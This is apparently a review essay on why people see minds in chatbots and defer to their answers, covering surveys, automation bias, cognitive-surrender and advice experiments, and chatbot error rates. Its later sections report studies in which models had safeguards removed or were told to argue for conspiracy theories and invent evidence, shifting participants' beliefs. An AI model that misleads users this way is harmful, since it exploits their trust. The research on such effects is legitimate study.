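*Elicited agent knowledge* is the knowledge that comes to mind when someone tries to make sense of a thing that acts. People know themselves and other people best, so they start from that knowledge and correct it if they know something more suitable and make the effort to use it. A chatbot writes in ordinary language and often in the first person, so knowledge of people comes to mind at once. Few users know much about tokens and probabilities, and knowing about them is of little help in guessing what the chatbot will write next. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) cites evidence that people under high cognitive load are especially likely to see mental capacities in machines,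 which fits the idea that correction takes effort.

*Effectance motivation* is the wish to understand and predict things well enough to deal with them. It increases when something behaves unpredictably. In later work by the same psychologists, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to describe them as having minds of their own. Users have a lot to explain when a chatbot answers well one moment and badly the next. Thinking "it misunderstood me" is useful because it leads them to rephrase the question, which often works.

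*Sociality motivation* is the desire for company, which leads lonely people to see more humanity in pets and gadgets. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening feels this desire more strongly than a programmer who wants a line of code. The theory therefore predicts that the same model will seem more like a person to some users than to others, and that each user's impression will change with the situation.

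*Mind perception* is the judgment of what mental capacities something has. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) showed that people make this judgment along at least two dimensions. *Experience* covers feelings such as hunger, fear, pain and joy, and *agency* covers planning, memory, self-control, communication and thought. In about 2,400 completed surveys covering 18 capacities, people compared pairs drawn from 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot, an adult and God, and judged which of the two was more capable of, for example, feeling pain or making plans. People rated a dog high in experience and low in agency, a robot moderate in agency and low in experience, and an adult high in both.

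A chatbot communicates and often seems to remember and plan, which are all signs of agency. Its only sign of experience is what it writes about feelings. If people judge it by these signs, they should attribute much agency to it and little experience.

### How many people think a chatbot has a mind

The most cited survey is *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024). According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, the researchers asked 300 people in the United States how often they used AI and had them read a short description of ChatGPT. Participants then rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly not) to 100 (clearly so), and also rated other mental states. According to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, two-thirds of those surveyed think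 AI tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness.

The 67% figure includes everyone who chose any number above the lowest. Someone who answered 5 out of 100 counts toward it, although most people would call that answer a near denial.

Frequent users attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT than occasional users did. Colombatto had expected the reverse because she thought regular use would make ChatGPT look more like a tool (McKenzie, 2024, *Tool or conscious entity?*). The survey can't show whether use leads people to see a mind in ChatGPT or whether people who see one use it more. Some experimental evidence supports the first possibility. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) cites a finding that reading as few as three answers from a language model increases the mental capacities people attribute to it.

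Their own study surveyed 410 Americans in the summer of 2024 and also examined whether such attributions were associated with taking advice. In it, 43% gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness, compared with 33% about a year earlier. The average rating was 22, but the median was 6, so a minority of high ratings pulled up the average. Participants also rated 20 other mental states. Those related to intelligence, such as reasoning, memory and planning, averaged 59 out of 100, while those related to experience, such as fear and happiness, averaged 12. The two-dimensional account of mind perception would predict this gap for a chatbot.

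Other surveys asked about belief more directly. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) describes a Global Dialogues survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries. Roughly a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was sentient or conscious. A gradual change of tone or an unprompted question that seemed curious impressed them more often than a statement of empathy did. Arabic speakers were much more skeptical than average, and southern Europeans were more open to the idea. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that about 17% of Americans thought some current AIs are sentient.

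| Survey | What counts as attributing a mind | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming, 300 Americans | Any rating of ChatGPT's consciousness above the lowest | 67% |
| Colombatto and colleagues, 410 Americans | The same | 57% |
| Global Dialogues, over 3,000 people in 70 countries | Having ever believed their chatbot sentient or conscious | About 33% |
| Sentience Institute, Americans in 2026 | Thinking some current AIs are sentient | 17% |

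The share falls as the question requires a firmer commitment from respondents. The surveys also sampled different people, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the wording. Still, the 67% figure is clearly a poor estimate of how many people believe they are talking to a conscious being.

Survey trends are a problem for any simple version of this view. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 18% of Americans already thought some AIs were sentient, though few of them could have had a fluent conversation with one. The share who saw AI as having feelings rose between 2021 and 2023 but was back at its 2021 level by 2026, Sentience Institute reports, even though far more people now use AI. If fluent conversation reliably made people believe in a mind, belief in AI sentience and belief in AI feelings should both have risen. Macrine's version is consistent with these results because it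 predicts how people respond in the moment, which can differ from what they believe.

*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which perceived consciousness depended more on whether a model reflected on its own thinking and expressed emotion than on how much it seemed to know. The same cue could make the model seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others. Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, include the phrase "I might be wrong" among the cues. Expressions of doubt usefully lowered readers' confidence in an answer in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, but the same words may also make a model seem more like a person.

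Chiarella and colleagues propose that fluent language works as a gate, so that people readily credit something with experience if it can talk and reflect, but give little credit to an octopus or a fish despite good evidence that it feels pain. The comparison with animals is useful, but the survey numbers don't fit the proposal very well. Participants rated ChatGPT's intelligence at 59 but its experience at only 12, so most of them didn't infer experience from intelligence. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) also notes that people generally attribute much less sentience to AI than to living things. People may therefore credit chatbots with more experience than the evidence warrants, but still not with more than they credit animals.

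### What makes writing seem human

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, studied which features of a text make readers think a person wrote it. In six experiments, 4,600 people read short self-descriptions from dating, freelancer and Airbnb host profiles. Half came from real users and half from language models that the researchers had trained on such profiles. Participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. They were no more accurate when they were paid for correct answers or told after each answer whether they had been right.

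The judges tended to agree with one another, so they weren't guessing at random. For 23% of the profiles, at least four out of five judges thought the author was a person, when chance would produce 16%. If that much agreement had come from valid signs, accuracy would have been 62% to 66%. Actual accuracy was lower, so the judges must have relied on the same signs, which didn't work. When asked for their reasons, 40% of participants mentioned content, such as family and life experiences, 28% mentioned grammar and 24% mentioned tone.

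The researchers then compared the features that affected judgments with the features that marked AI-written profiles.

| Feature of the profile | Change in odds that readers thought it AI-written | Change in odds that it was AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Nonsense | +11% | +23% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Contractions | −5% | +13% |
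| First-person pronouns | −8% | No clear link |
| Family words | −9% | No clear link |

Readers correctly took repetition and nonsense as signs of machine-written text but gave repetition far too little weight. They took contractions, grammatical problems and rare word pairs as evidence for the wrong kind of author. First-person pronouns and talk of family suggest a person's life, but they did not help distinguish model text from human text, because a model trained on people's profiles writes about family as often as people do. Judging by repetition and nonsense alone would have given an accuracy of 59%.

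In three of the six experiments, the researchers used these mistakes to select or generate profiles that readers would probably take for human. Participants judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. These profiles contained more of what readers look for, though the model itself was no more capable.

The models were versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Newer models rarely lapse into nonsense or repeat themselves in a 60-word profile, so the two signs that worked have probably lost most of their value. The effects in the table are also small, and a statistical model built from such features predicted participants' judgments correctly only 58% of the time. Participants also didn't know who had written each text, whereas chatbot users do. The experiments therefore show what readers associate with a human author, but not that the same features lead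 people to see a mind in something they know is a program.

### Linguistic pareidolia and the invented source

Freire and colleagues address the case in which readers know that they are dealing with a computer. They use the term *linguistic pareidolia* for the impression of a mind behind the text, after pareidolia, the experience of seeing faces in clouds. Language was long the best available evidence of thought. Descartes held that no machine could arrange words suitably in every situation, and Turing made conversation the test in his imitation game. Until recently, no machine could hold a varied conversation. Language models now write coherently, refer to themselves and express emotion, and readers see a mind in these patterns. Knowing that the partner is a computer may not remove the impression.

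The argument is that the strength of a reader's impression does not match the strength of the evidence for the capacity the reader attributes to the model. Freire and colleagues accept that some attributions could still be correct. Their comparison with seeing faces in clouds is structural, and it is weaker in one respect than its name suggests. A cloud's shape has nothing to do with faces, whereas a model's text follows patterns in writing by people who did have thoughts and feelings. A closer look at a cloud also settles whether it contains a face, but no such inspection settles what a language model understands.

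Kubsch extends the argument to what readers do with the speaker they seem to perceive. When people can't judge a claim themselves, they usually judge its source. In a plain chat, a model's answer draws on more texts than it can list, so readers have little information with which to check a source's record and interests. They still try, by imagining an author based on the answer's tone and vocabulary and their own idea of what an expert is like. They then check this "fabricated referent", and the result feels like knowledge of a source.

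Kubsch's argument also explains how a reader could reject a right answer. Suppose two people read the same formal, technical answer about a treatment. One thinks of science as settled and imagines the author as an expert whom ordinary people shouldn't question. The other comes from a community that researchers have harmed and imagines an author to be wary of. The first may accept the answer and the second reject it, though neither has examined the claim. Kubsch suggests testing the account with claims that readers can't assess. If the account is right, well-calibrated readers will look elsewhere or suspend judgment, while the others will judge the claim by the author they imagine.

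The argument is weak where it moves from readers having no source to readers inventing one. Kubsch supports this step with Nass and Moon's work, but rating a computer politely or applying gender stereotypes to it is very different from imagining an expert. A reader could just as easily rely on a belief about machines, such as that computers are accurate, without imagining anyone. The claim that readers have no real source to check is also too strong when a chatbot cites web pages they can open.

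### Social habit without belief

One objection to this view is that people talk to chatbots as if to a person without believing that they are talking to one. Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 of "powerful delusional thinking" among ELIZA's users, but Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten attitudes that could lead someone to say "ChatGPT is conscious", and only two are delusions. A survey respondent may be giving the answer that seems expected, and a member of an online fan group may be showing loyalty to the group. A user may be playing along, as people do with cartoon characters, or may treat a chatbot as conscious out of caution, without thinking that it is. Companies can also use such language strategically. The makers of the companion chatbot Replika market it as an "empathetic friend" but say on their website that it is not sentient.

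Shevlin draws a similar distinction between ironic attributions, like those people make to characters in a novel, and unironic ones, which they would stand by if asked. Some are clearly unironic. In 2022, for example, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that the company's model LaMDA was conscious and sought legal representation for it. Most users are harder to classify, and some may not know how seriously they mean their attributions. Shevlin also doubts that irony will last, because the first-person pronouns, emotional language and relationship-building of companion chatbots weaken it.

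This reply greatly weakens the survey evidence, which consists entirely of what people say. It does much less to weaken Nass and Moon's version of the view, since they never claimed that people believed computers had minds. Peters points out that someone can sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it. To find out how common that is, researchers would have to measure behavior or reaction times as well as opinions. The limited evidence suggests that the two kinds of measure often give different results. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* describes research on machines with bodies in which most indirect signs of mind perception did not match what people stated.

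### Attributions that may be correct

Another reply is that people may be partly right to treat a language model as a person. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that the easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is to assume that it wants to protect its queen. He called this the *intentional stance*, and taking it implies nothing about what the program is like inside. But if treating a chatbot as having beliefs and goals predicts its answers well, we need to explain why.

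Shevlin argues that some mental words are *shallow*, meaning that they apply to anything that behaves and functions in the right way. Belief and desire may be like this. Others are *deep*, because they also require a particular mechanism. Nausea, for example, depends on a specific kind of body. A language model might then have something like beliefs without being able to feel sick. Saying that the model only predicts words doesn't show that it has no beliefs, just as describing a person's nerve cells doesn't show that the person has none.

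Models' statements about themselves are poor evidence on either count. People often write about their feelings, so a model trained on their writing would do the same whether or not it had any. Shevlin gives the example of Claudius, a version of Claude that ran a vending business in the offices of its developer, Anthropic. It told customers it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

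Freire and colleagues are more skeptical and find too little support for attributing humanlike understanding or reasoning to language models. They argue that models reason less robustly than people and are worse at transferring what they have learned, though this argument loses force as models improve. They also argue that models learn from text alone, without a body or a place in a community, and better performance wouldn't answer that objection. On consciousness, they cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent put the chance that any AI system had subjective experience in 2024 at 1%.

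Ordinary users seem to make much the same distinction, since their ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. These ratings look more like a rough, partly defensible judgment of what a chatbot can do than a sign that people were fooled by a machine that talks. But even a reader who is right to credit a chatbot with reasoning can wrongly assume that it resembles a person in other ways, for example that it must have read a paper it explains well.

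## The view that people defer to a machine to save effort

The explanations so far depend on how a chatbot writes. But people also follow machines that don't write, as when a driver obeys a navigation system although the road looks wrong. On this view, people accept a chatbot's answers for much the same reasons, either because they expect a machine to be accurate and neutral or because it saves them the work of finding an answer. How the chatbot writes then matters less, and people would accept many of the same wrong answers from a device that displayed a single word.

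The belief that machines are accurate and the wish to save effort often go together, but they predict different behavior when an answer becomes more important. Someone who consults a machine because they believe it is accurate should do so at least as often as before, while someone who mainly wants to avoid thinking should do so less, because thinking is now worth the effort.

### Automation bias and beliefs about machines

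Researchers studied this kind of deference in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of helpful automation *disuse*. Misuse can lead people to stop monitoring a system or to make biased decisions. How well they monitor it depends partly on their workload and on the system's reliability and consistency. For example, a pilot has little reason to keep checking a dial if its warning light has always been reliable.

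*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which an operator misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer of these errors when they had to account for the accuracy of their decisions. Accepting a chatbot's false answer is like an error of commission, except that the user often has no evidence against it. A warning light's record is a fair guide to its next signal because the light does only one job, but a chatbot answers questions on any subject, and its accuracy on one may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

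The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls a stock belief about machines the *machine heuristic*. It has a positive form, that machines are accurate, objective and free of bias, and a negative form, that they lack intuition and judgment. *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023) describes work by Sundar and Kim in which simple cues that users were dealing with a machine brought the positive qualities to mind. Sundar and Kim used this to explain why people sometimes prefer to give personal information to a machine. Labeling a chatbot "AI" is enough to provide such a cue.

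The same person can hold both beliefs. In *Machine heuristic* (2024), Yang and Sundar developed a seven-item scale for the heuristic and identified six groups of words that people use for machines. Three are favorable (expert, efficient and fair), while the others are rigid, superfluous and complex. Which belief comes to mind may depend on the task, so a user might trust a chatbot with a calculation but not with a quarrel between friends.

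Recent evidence raises some doubt about how much labelling a source as a machine affects people's judgments. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short tweet from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Across the whole sample, the source made no significant difference to how credible, objective or accurate people found the tweet. People who endorsed the machine heuristic gave higher ratings in general, and ratings differed between the two sources only among those who endorsed it strongly. If people who endorse the heuristic also give human journalists higher ratings, the scale used to measure endorsement may partly measure a general readiness to trust.

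### Trust redirected from people to AI

Distrust of people may also make machines more attractive. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) examined content moderation (deciding which posts a website should remove) and found that users who distrusted other people tended to think more positively about machines. Fear of AI and political ideology also helped predict which form of the heuristic a user would apply.

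Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas use the term *deferred trust* for shifting trust from humans to AI. They gave 55 undergraduates in Colombia 30 situations and asked whom they would turn to in each: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The situations ranged from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone. Students chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%. They mostly preferred AI for facts and people for social and moral questions. Students who had less trust in priests, peers and adults chose AI more often.

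This pattern could arise without any shift of trust from humans to AI. The students had to choose one of five advisers, three of them human, so anyone who avoided the human advisers had to pick a machine. A student who distrusted all five equally could still appear to trust AI. The study also recorded only whom students would consult, and someone who asks a chatbot about the light bulb may still doubt the answer. Distrust of humans is a plausible reason for consulting AI, but there is little evidence yet that it makes people accept more wrong answers.

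### Cognitive surrender

*Cognitive surrender* means adopting an AI's answer with little or no thinking of one's own. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but still reason about the whole. They regard AI as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. Their experiments are informative even for readers who think of AI as just another adviser.

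The questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions in a laboratory. 121 worked alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o whenever they liked. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

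| | Worked alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Questions on which people consulted the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time (overreliance) and rejected its right answers 7.3% of the time (underreliance). They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since they rejected wrong answers nearly three times as often as right ones.

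But the 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, so someone who had already thought "10 cents" before seeing the chatbot agree would count as following it. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. That fall includes questions on which people never consulted the chatbot. If the chatbot made no difference to those, the fall on the remaining questions was about 27 percentage points (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

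People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those who worked alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Each person gave a single rating for the whole test, so these figures don't show how sure people were of the answers on which the chatbot misled them. In a later experiment, 450 people rated their confidence after every question. Average confidence was 82.2% with the chatbot available and 77.5% without it. The chatbot's errors made people less accurate, but their confidence did not differ significantly between questions it got right and questions it got wrong.

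*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports a different result for confidence. People mostly accepted an AI assistant's wrong answers to questions about videos, and accuracy fell to about 20% on questions where they hadn't watched the relevant part. But their confidence was almost the same with and without the assistant. People can therefore accept a wrong answer without feeling surer of it, and whether they feel surer may depend on the task.

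If people defer to save effort, we might expect a time limit to make them defer more. Shaw and Nave tested this with 485 people, some of whom had only 30 seconds per question. Those under time pressure consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of questions and followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 53.9% and 74.6% for the others. These results count against the view less than they seem to, because consulting a chatbot also uses up some of the 30 seconds.

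Pay and feedback had a clearer effect. In the experiment with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback, and accepted slightly more of its right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. But wrong advice still lowered their accuracy from 64.2% with no chatbot to 45.5%, a larger drop than in the other group (42.4% to 30.7%). Since participants received the pay and feedback together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

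When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases of following a wrong answer as surrender, but the final answer doesn't show how much the participant thought before giving it. A participant may have worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, or reached the same wrong answer alone.

Differences between participants give some support to both explanations of deference. People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow wrong advice, which fits the machine heuristic. Wrong advice was more likely to be resisted by people who enjoy effortful thinking, as one would expect if people defer to save effort. However, participants rated their trust after the test, so following the chatbot may have influenced their ratings.

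The results also don't imply that people would do better without a chatbot. In the first experiment, right advice added 25.2 percentage points to accuracy and wrong advice subtracted 14.3. If those effects stayed the same, access to a chatbot would raise average accuracy whenever the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave say surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

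### How AI advice affects willingness to say "I don't know"

Someone who doesn't know an answer can also decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this choice with 3,132 people.

All participants received the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could decline to answer any of them. Text on the web seldom mentions such details, so language models tend to make them up. The researchers used the model Step 3.5 Flash, which got nearly all the questions wrong. They counted blanks, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" as declining, but not a hesitant guess such as "green?".

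In Study 1a, with 314 participants, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the model declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b, with 310 new participants, showed anyone who asked for advice one of three stored answers to the question. Participants in this study declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

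Studies 2 to 4 also varied whether accuracy affected pay. When it did, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. Study 2 (812 people) explained the payment rule once, at the start. Studies 3 (843 people) and 4 (853 people) repeated it at every question.

| Study | Pay for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
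|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (advice on request) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 (advice on request) | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (advice on request) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 (advice on request) | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice always shown) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (advice always shown) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 3, unpaid participants gave wrong answers to about 40% of the questions without AI and 88% with it. Of that increase, 30 percentage points came from fewer people declining to answer and 17 from fewer correct answers. If the advice had only filled gaps in people's knowledge, the share of correct answers would not have fallen, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

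Unpaid participants with AI were about as accurate as they would have been if they had copied every answer. Although the researchers describe the stored answers as incorrect, one of the 18 (a green turtle) counts as correct under their scoring. Another (white uniforms with blue trim) would count if a participant shortened it to "white". Someone who copied every answer would therefore be right 6% to 11% of the time, and the unpaid groups with AI were right 7% to 11% of the time.

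After every question, participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. The unpaid group averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Part of the gap could come from people who declined to answer and then reported low confidence, but even if they had all entered zero, the average for the answers people did give without AI would have been only about 36. Average confidence without AI was close to the 28% of questions that people got right, while average confidence with AI exceeded accuracy by about 66 percentage points.

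### What paying for accuracy changed

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that paying people for accuracy would make them decline more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. In Study 2, payment had no significant effect on how often participants declined, possibly because they saw the rule only once. In Study 3, payment made participants decline more often, by similar amounts with and without AI. In Study 4, the increase was significant only with AI. There was no evidence in any of the studies that AI weakened the effect. Even so, paid participants with AI declined far less often than unpaid participants without it.

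Payment also improved accuracy among people with AI, partly because they asked for advice less often (4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in Study 2, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3). People who relied on the AI only because they believed it was accurate would have had no reason to consult it less when accuracy earned money, so some of the unpaid reliance was probably a way to avoid thinking. But paid participants still asked about most of the questions, so either 10 cents wasn't enough to make them think or many of them did expect the advice to be right.

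Under the payment rule, answering a question pays on average only when the chance of being right is above one half. Paid participants with AI in Study 3 answered 92% of the questions and were right on about 17% of those. That implies an average loss of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI. The incentive was small in absolute terms, but not trivial compared with the base payment of 30 pence for taking part.

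In Study 4, the advice appeared beside every question whether or not people wanted it, much as search engines now put AI summaries above their results. People declined about as rarely as when they had to ask for it, so deference doesn't depend on choosing to consult the AI. Payment raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% even though the advice stayed on the screen, so some people must have ignored it.

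### What the film questions isolate

The advice was nearly always wrong, so Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's deference can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants had no reason to suspect that the researchers had chosen questions on which the model would fail. Someone who expects an AI to be right 80% of the time has good reason to give its answer, even if a wrong one costs 10 cents.

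The design separates the effect of having an answer available from the benefit of that answer being correct. In most studies of advice, accepting the advice also improves accuracy. Here, people almost stopped declining to answer, even though they gained nothing by it.

The experiments can't estimate how much harm AI advice does in everyday use, because the researchers chose both the questions and the model so that the advice would fail. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the question about Monica's vehicle but were often right on the others. It is still unknown whether advice that is usually correct causes an equal drop in how often people decline to answer. If it does, much of that drop would be an improvement, because people would be correctly answering questions they would otherwise have left blank.

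### Whether these results need a fluent speaker

From Study 1b on, Marcoccia and colleagues showed participants a stored answer of one or two sentences that they couldn't reply to. This makes it less likely that participants deferred because they felt they were talking to someone. But the answers were fluent and detailed. According to one, Monica drives a 2007 Fiat 500, a car that reflects her practical and resourceful nature. A reader could take such invented detail as a sign of knowledge, as readers do with detail from people.

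Shaw and Nave attribute surrender partly to fluent, confident answers. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that fluency may lead people to answer too readily, but that trust in AI or the lower effort of committing to a ready answer could instead be the cause. Neither group varied the wording or the source of the advice, so their results fit all of these explanations.

No control condition presented the same wrong answer as a bare label, such as "Fiat 500", or had a person give it. The table compares the results expected if each proposed cause acted alone.

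| Advice, compared with a fluent answer from an AI | If a ready answer saves effort | If people think machines are accurate | If fluent wording persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer from an AI | Same deference | Same deference | Less deference |
| Fluent answer from a person | Same deference | Less deference | Same deference |
| Bare answer from a person | Same deference | Less deference | Less deference |

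Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, made a comparison similar to the first one, but on other tasks. Bare hints from an AI persuaded 17% of people, while conversations with one persuaded 42%. A ready answer was therefore enough to persuade some people, but more were persuaded when the AI could argue for it.

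## The view that most reliance on language models is reasonable

Changing one's mind after hearing an argument is often right, and so is trusting a source that is usually correct. On the fourth view, people who rely on chatbots are mostly doing one or the other. They will accept some errors, as they do when they rely on doctors or encyclopedias, but checking everything would burden them more than the errors do.

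### Mercier's case against gullibility

Hugo Mercier makes the general argument in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He starts from an idea about animal signals that the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague developed. If listening to others did animals more harm than good, natural selection would favor those that ignored them, and communication would die out. People still listen to each other, so listening must have benefited them on average, and for that they needed some way to reject harmful messages.

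The book's website, *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, calls this capacity *open vigilance* because it lets people change their minds on good evidence as well as guard against bad evidence. Mercier accepts that people spread wild rumors and fall for quack medicine, but he sees these as faults in mechanisms that otherwise work well. The podcast 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, summarizes his view as being that misinformation is barely a problem today.

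Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that people are much less gullible than their reputation suggests, but finds the claim that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful far less persuasive. The distinction matters for chatbots because someone who is hard to fool about most things can still believe a source that supplies convincing evidence on a subject they know little about.

There is good evidence that people respond to arguments. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 participants in which talking to a language model reduced confidence in conspiracy theories and other inaccurate beliefs. This happened whether participants thought they were hearing from a person or an AI, which suggests the message mattered more than its source. Thomas Costello, who studies such conversations, told Carnegie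 Mellon University that results like these are a reason for optimism about people's willingness to update their beliefs.

### Whether true claims have an advantage

If people respond to good arguments, a model should be more persuasive when it argues for true claims than for false ones, because true claims have more good evidence behind them. Costello and colleagues tested this in experiments on conspiracy theories. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. The table shows how far belief moved, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the first three experiments.

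| Model | Participants | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, falsehood was about as persuasive as truth. Instructing the model to be accurate cut its misleading effect by roughly two-thirds and left its debunking effect almost unchanged. The misleading effect fell partly because the model failed to promote a theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting facts. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, because carefully selected true statements can mislead.

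A fourth experiment gave 1,272 people one of four newer models, each allowed to invent evidence. When Grok 4 promoted a theory, 82% of its claims were false, yet belief rose by 20.9 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Truth had a clear advantage in average belief only when the model favored it. The advantage therefore came from the model rather than from listeners, which counts against the strongest form of Mercier's view.

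Other results better support the view that most reliance is reasonable. In the first experiment, 16% of people shifted their belief by at least 40 points when the model debunked a theory, compared with 7% when it promoted one. Debunking also had a much larger effect than promoting did on what people were willing to post on social media, perhaps because people are more careful when their reputation is at stake. Participants had picked theories they were unsure about, so they had few firm beliefs that a false claim could contradict. The experiments therefore show that people are easy to mislead when they have little to check a claim against, but they don't show that people will believe anything.

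### How often chatbots are wrong in ordinary use

Defenders of everyday reliance object that experiments exaggerate the harm by using chatbots that are made to mislead or err. Costello and colleagues told their models to mislead people, which chatbot companies don't normally do. Other experiments plant errors. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, and nearly all of the advice was wrong on the film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues used. The defenders are right that the error rate matters. If people accept 80% of wrong answers, they end up with 40 errors in every 100 answers from a chatbot that is wrong half the time, but four from one that is wrong 5% of the time. However, people might accept more than 80% of wrong answers outside the laboratory, because they tend to stop watching a system that rarely fails.

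The strength of this objection depends on how often current models are wrong, which researchers have measured on very different questions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used two language models to grade 14 models' first answers to 70 factual questions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) includes accuracy scores for 12,681 claims that a chatbot made in conversations about 60 issues. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) covers questions about emerging news. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports on the AI summaries above Google's search results.

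Chatbots do worse on some practical subjects. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) relays findings about their answers on how to vote, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers elections more broadly. Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) reports that questions about money produced the highest error rate.

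| Subject | What counts as an error | Error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Wrong first answer | About 4% | *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* |
| 60 issues under discussion | A claim scoring 50 or less out of 100 for accuracy | 4.3% | *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* |
| Facts looked up on Google | Wrong AI summary | 9% | The Decoder |
| Emerging news | Wrong answer | 11.9% | *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* |
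| How to vote | Outdated or inaccurate answer | 13.9% | Bot Mutiny |
| Elections | At least one factual error in the answer | Nearly 36% | Bloomberg Government |
| Finance | Failure to answer correctly | 57% | Randall |

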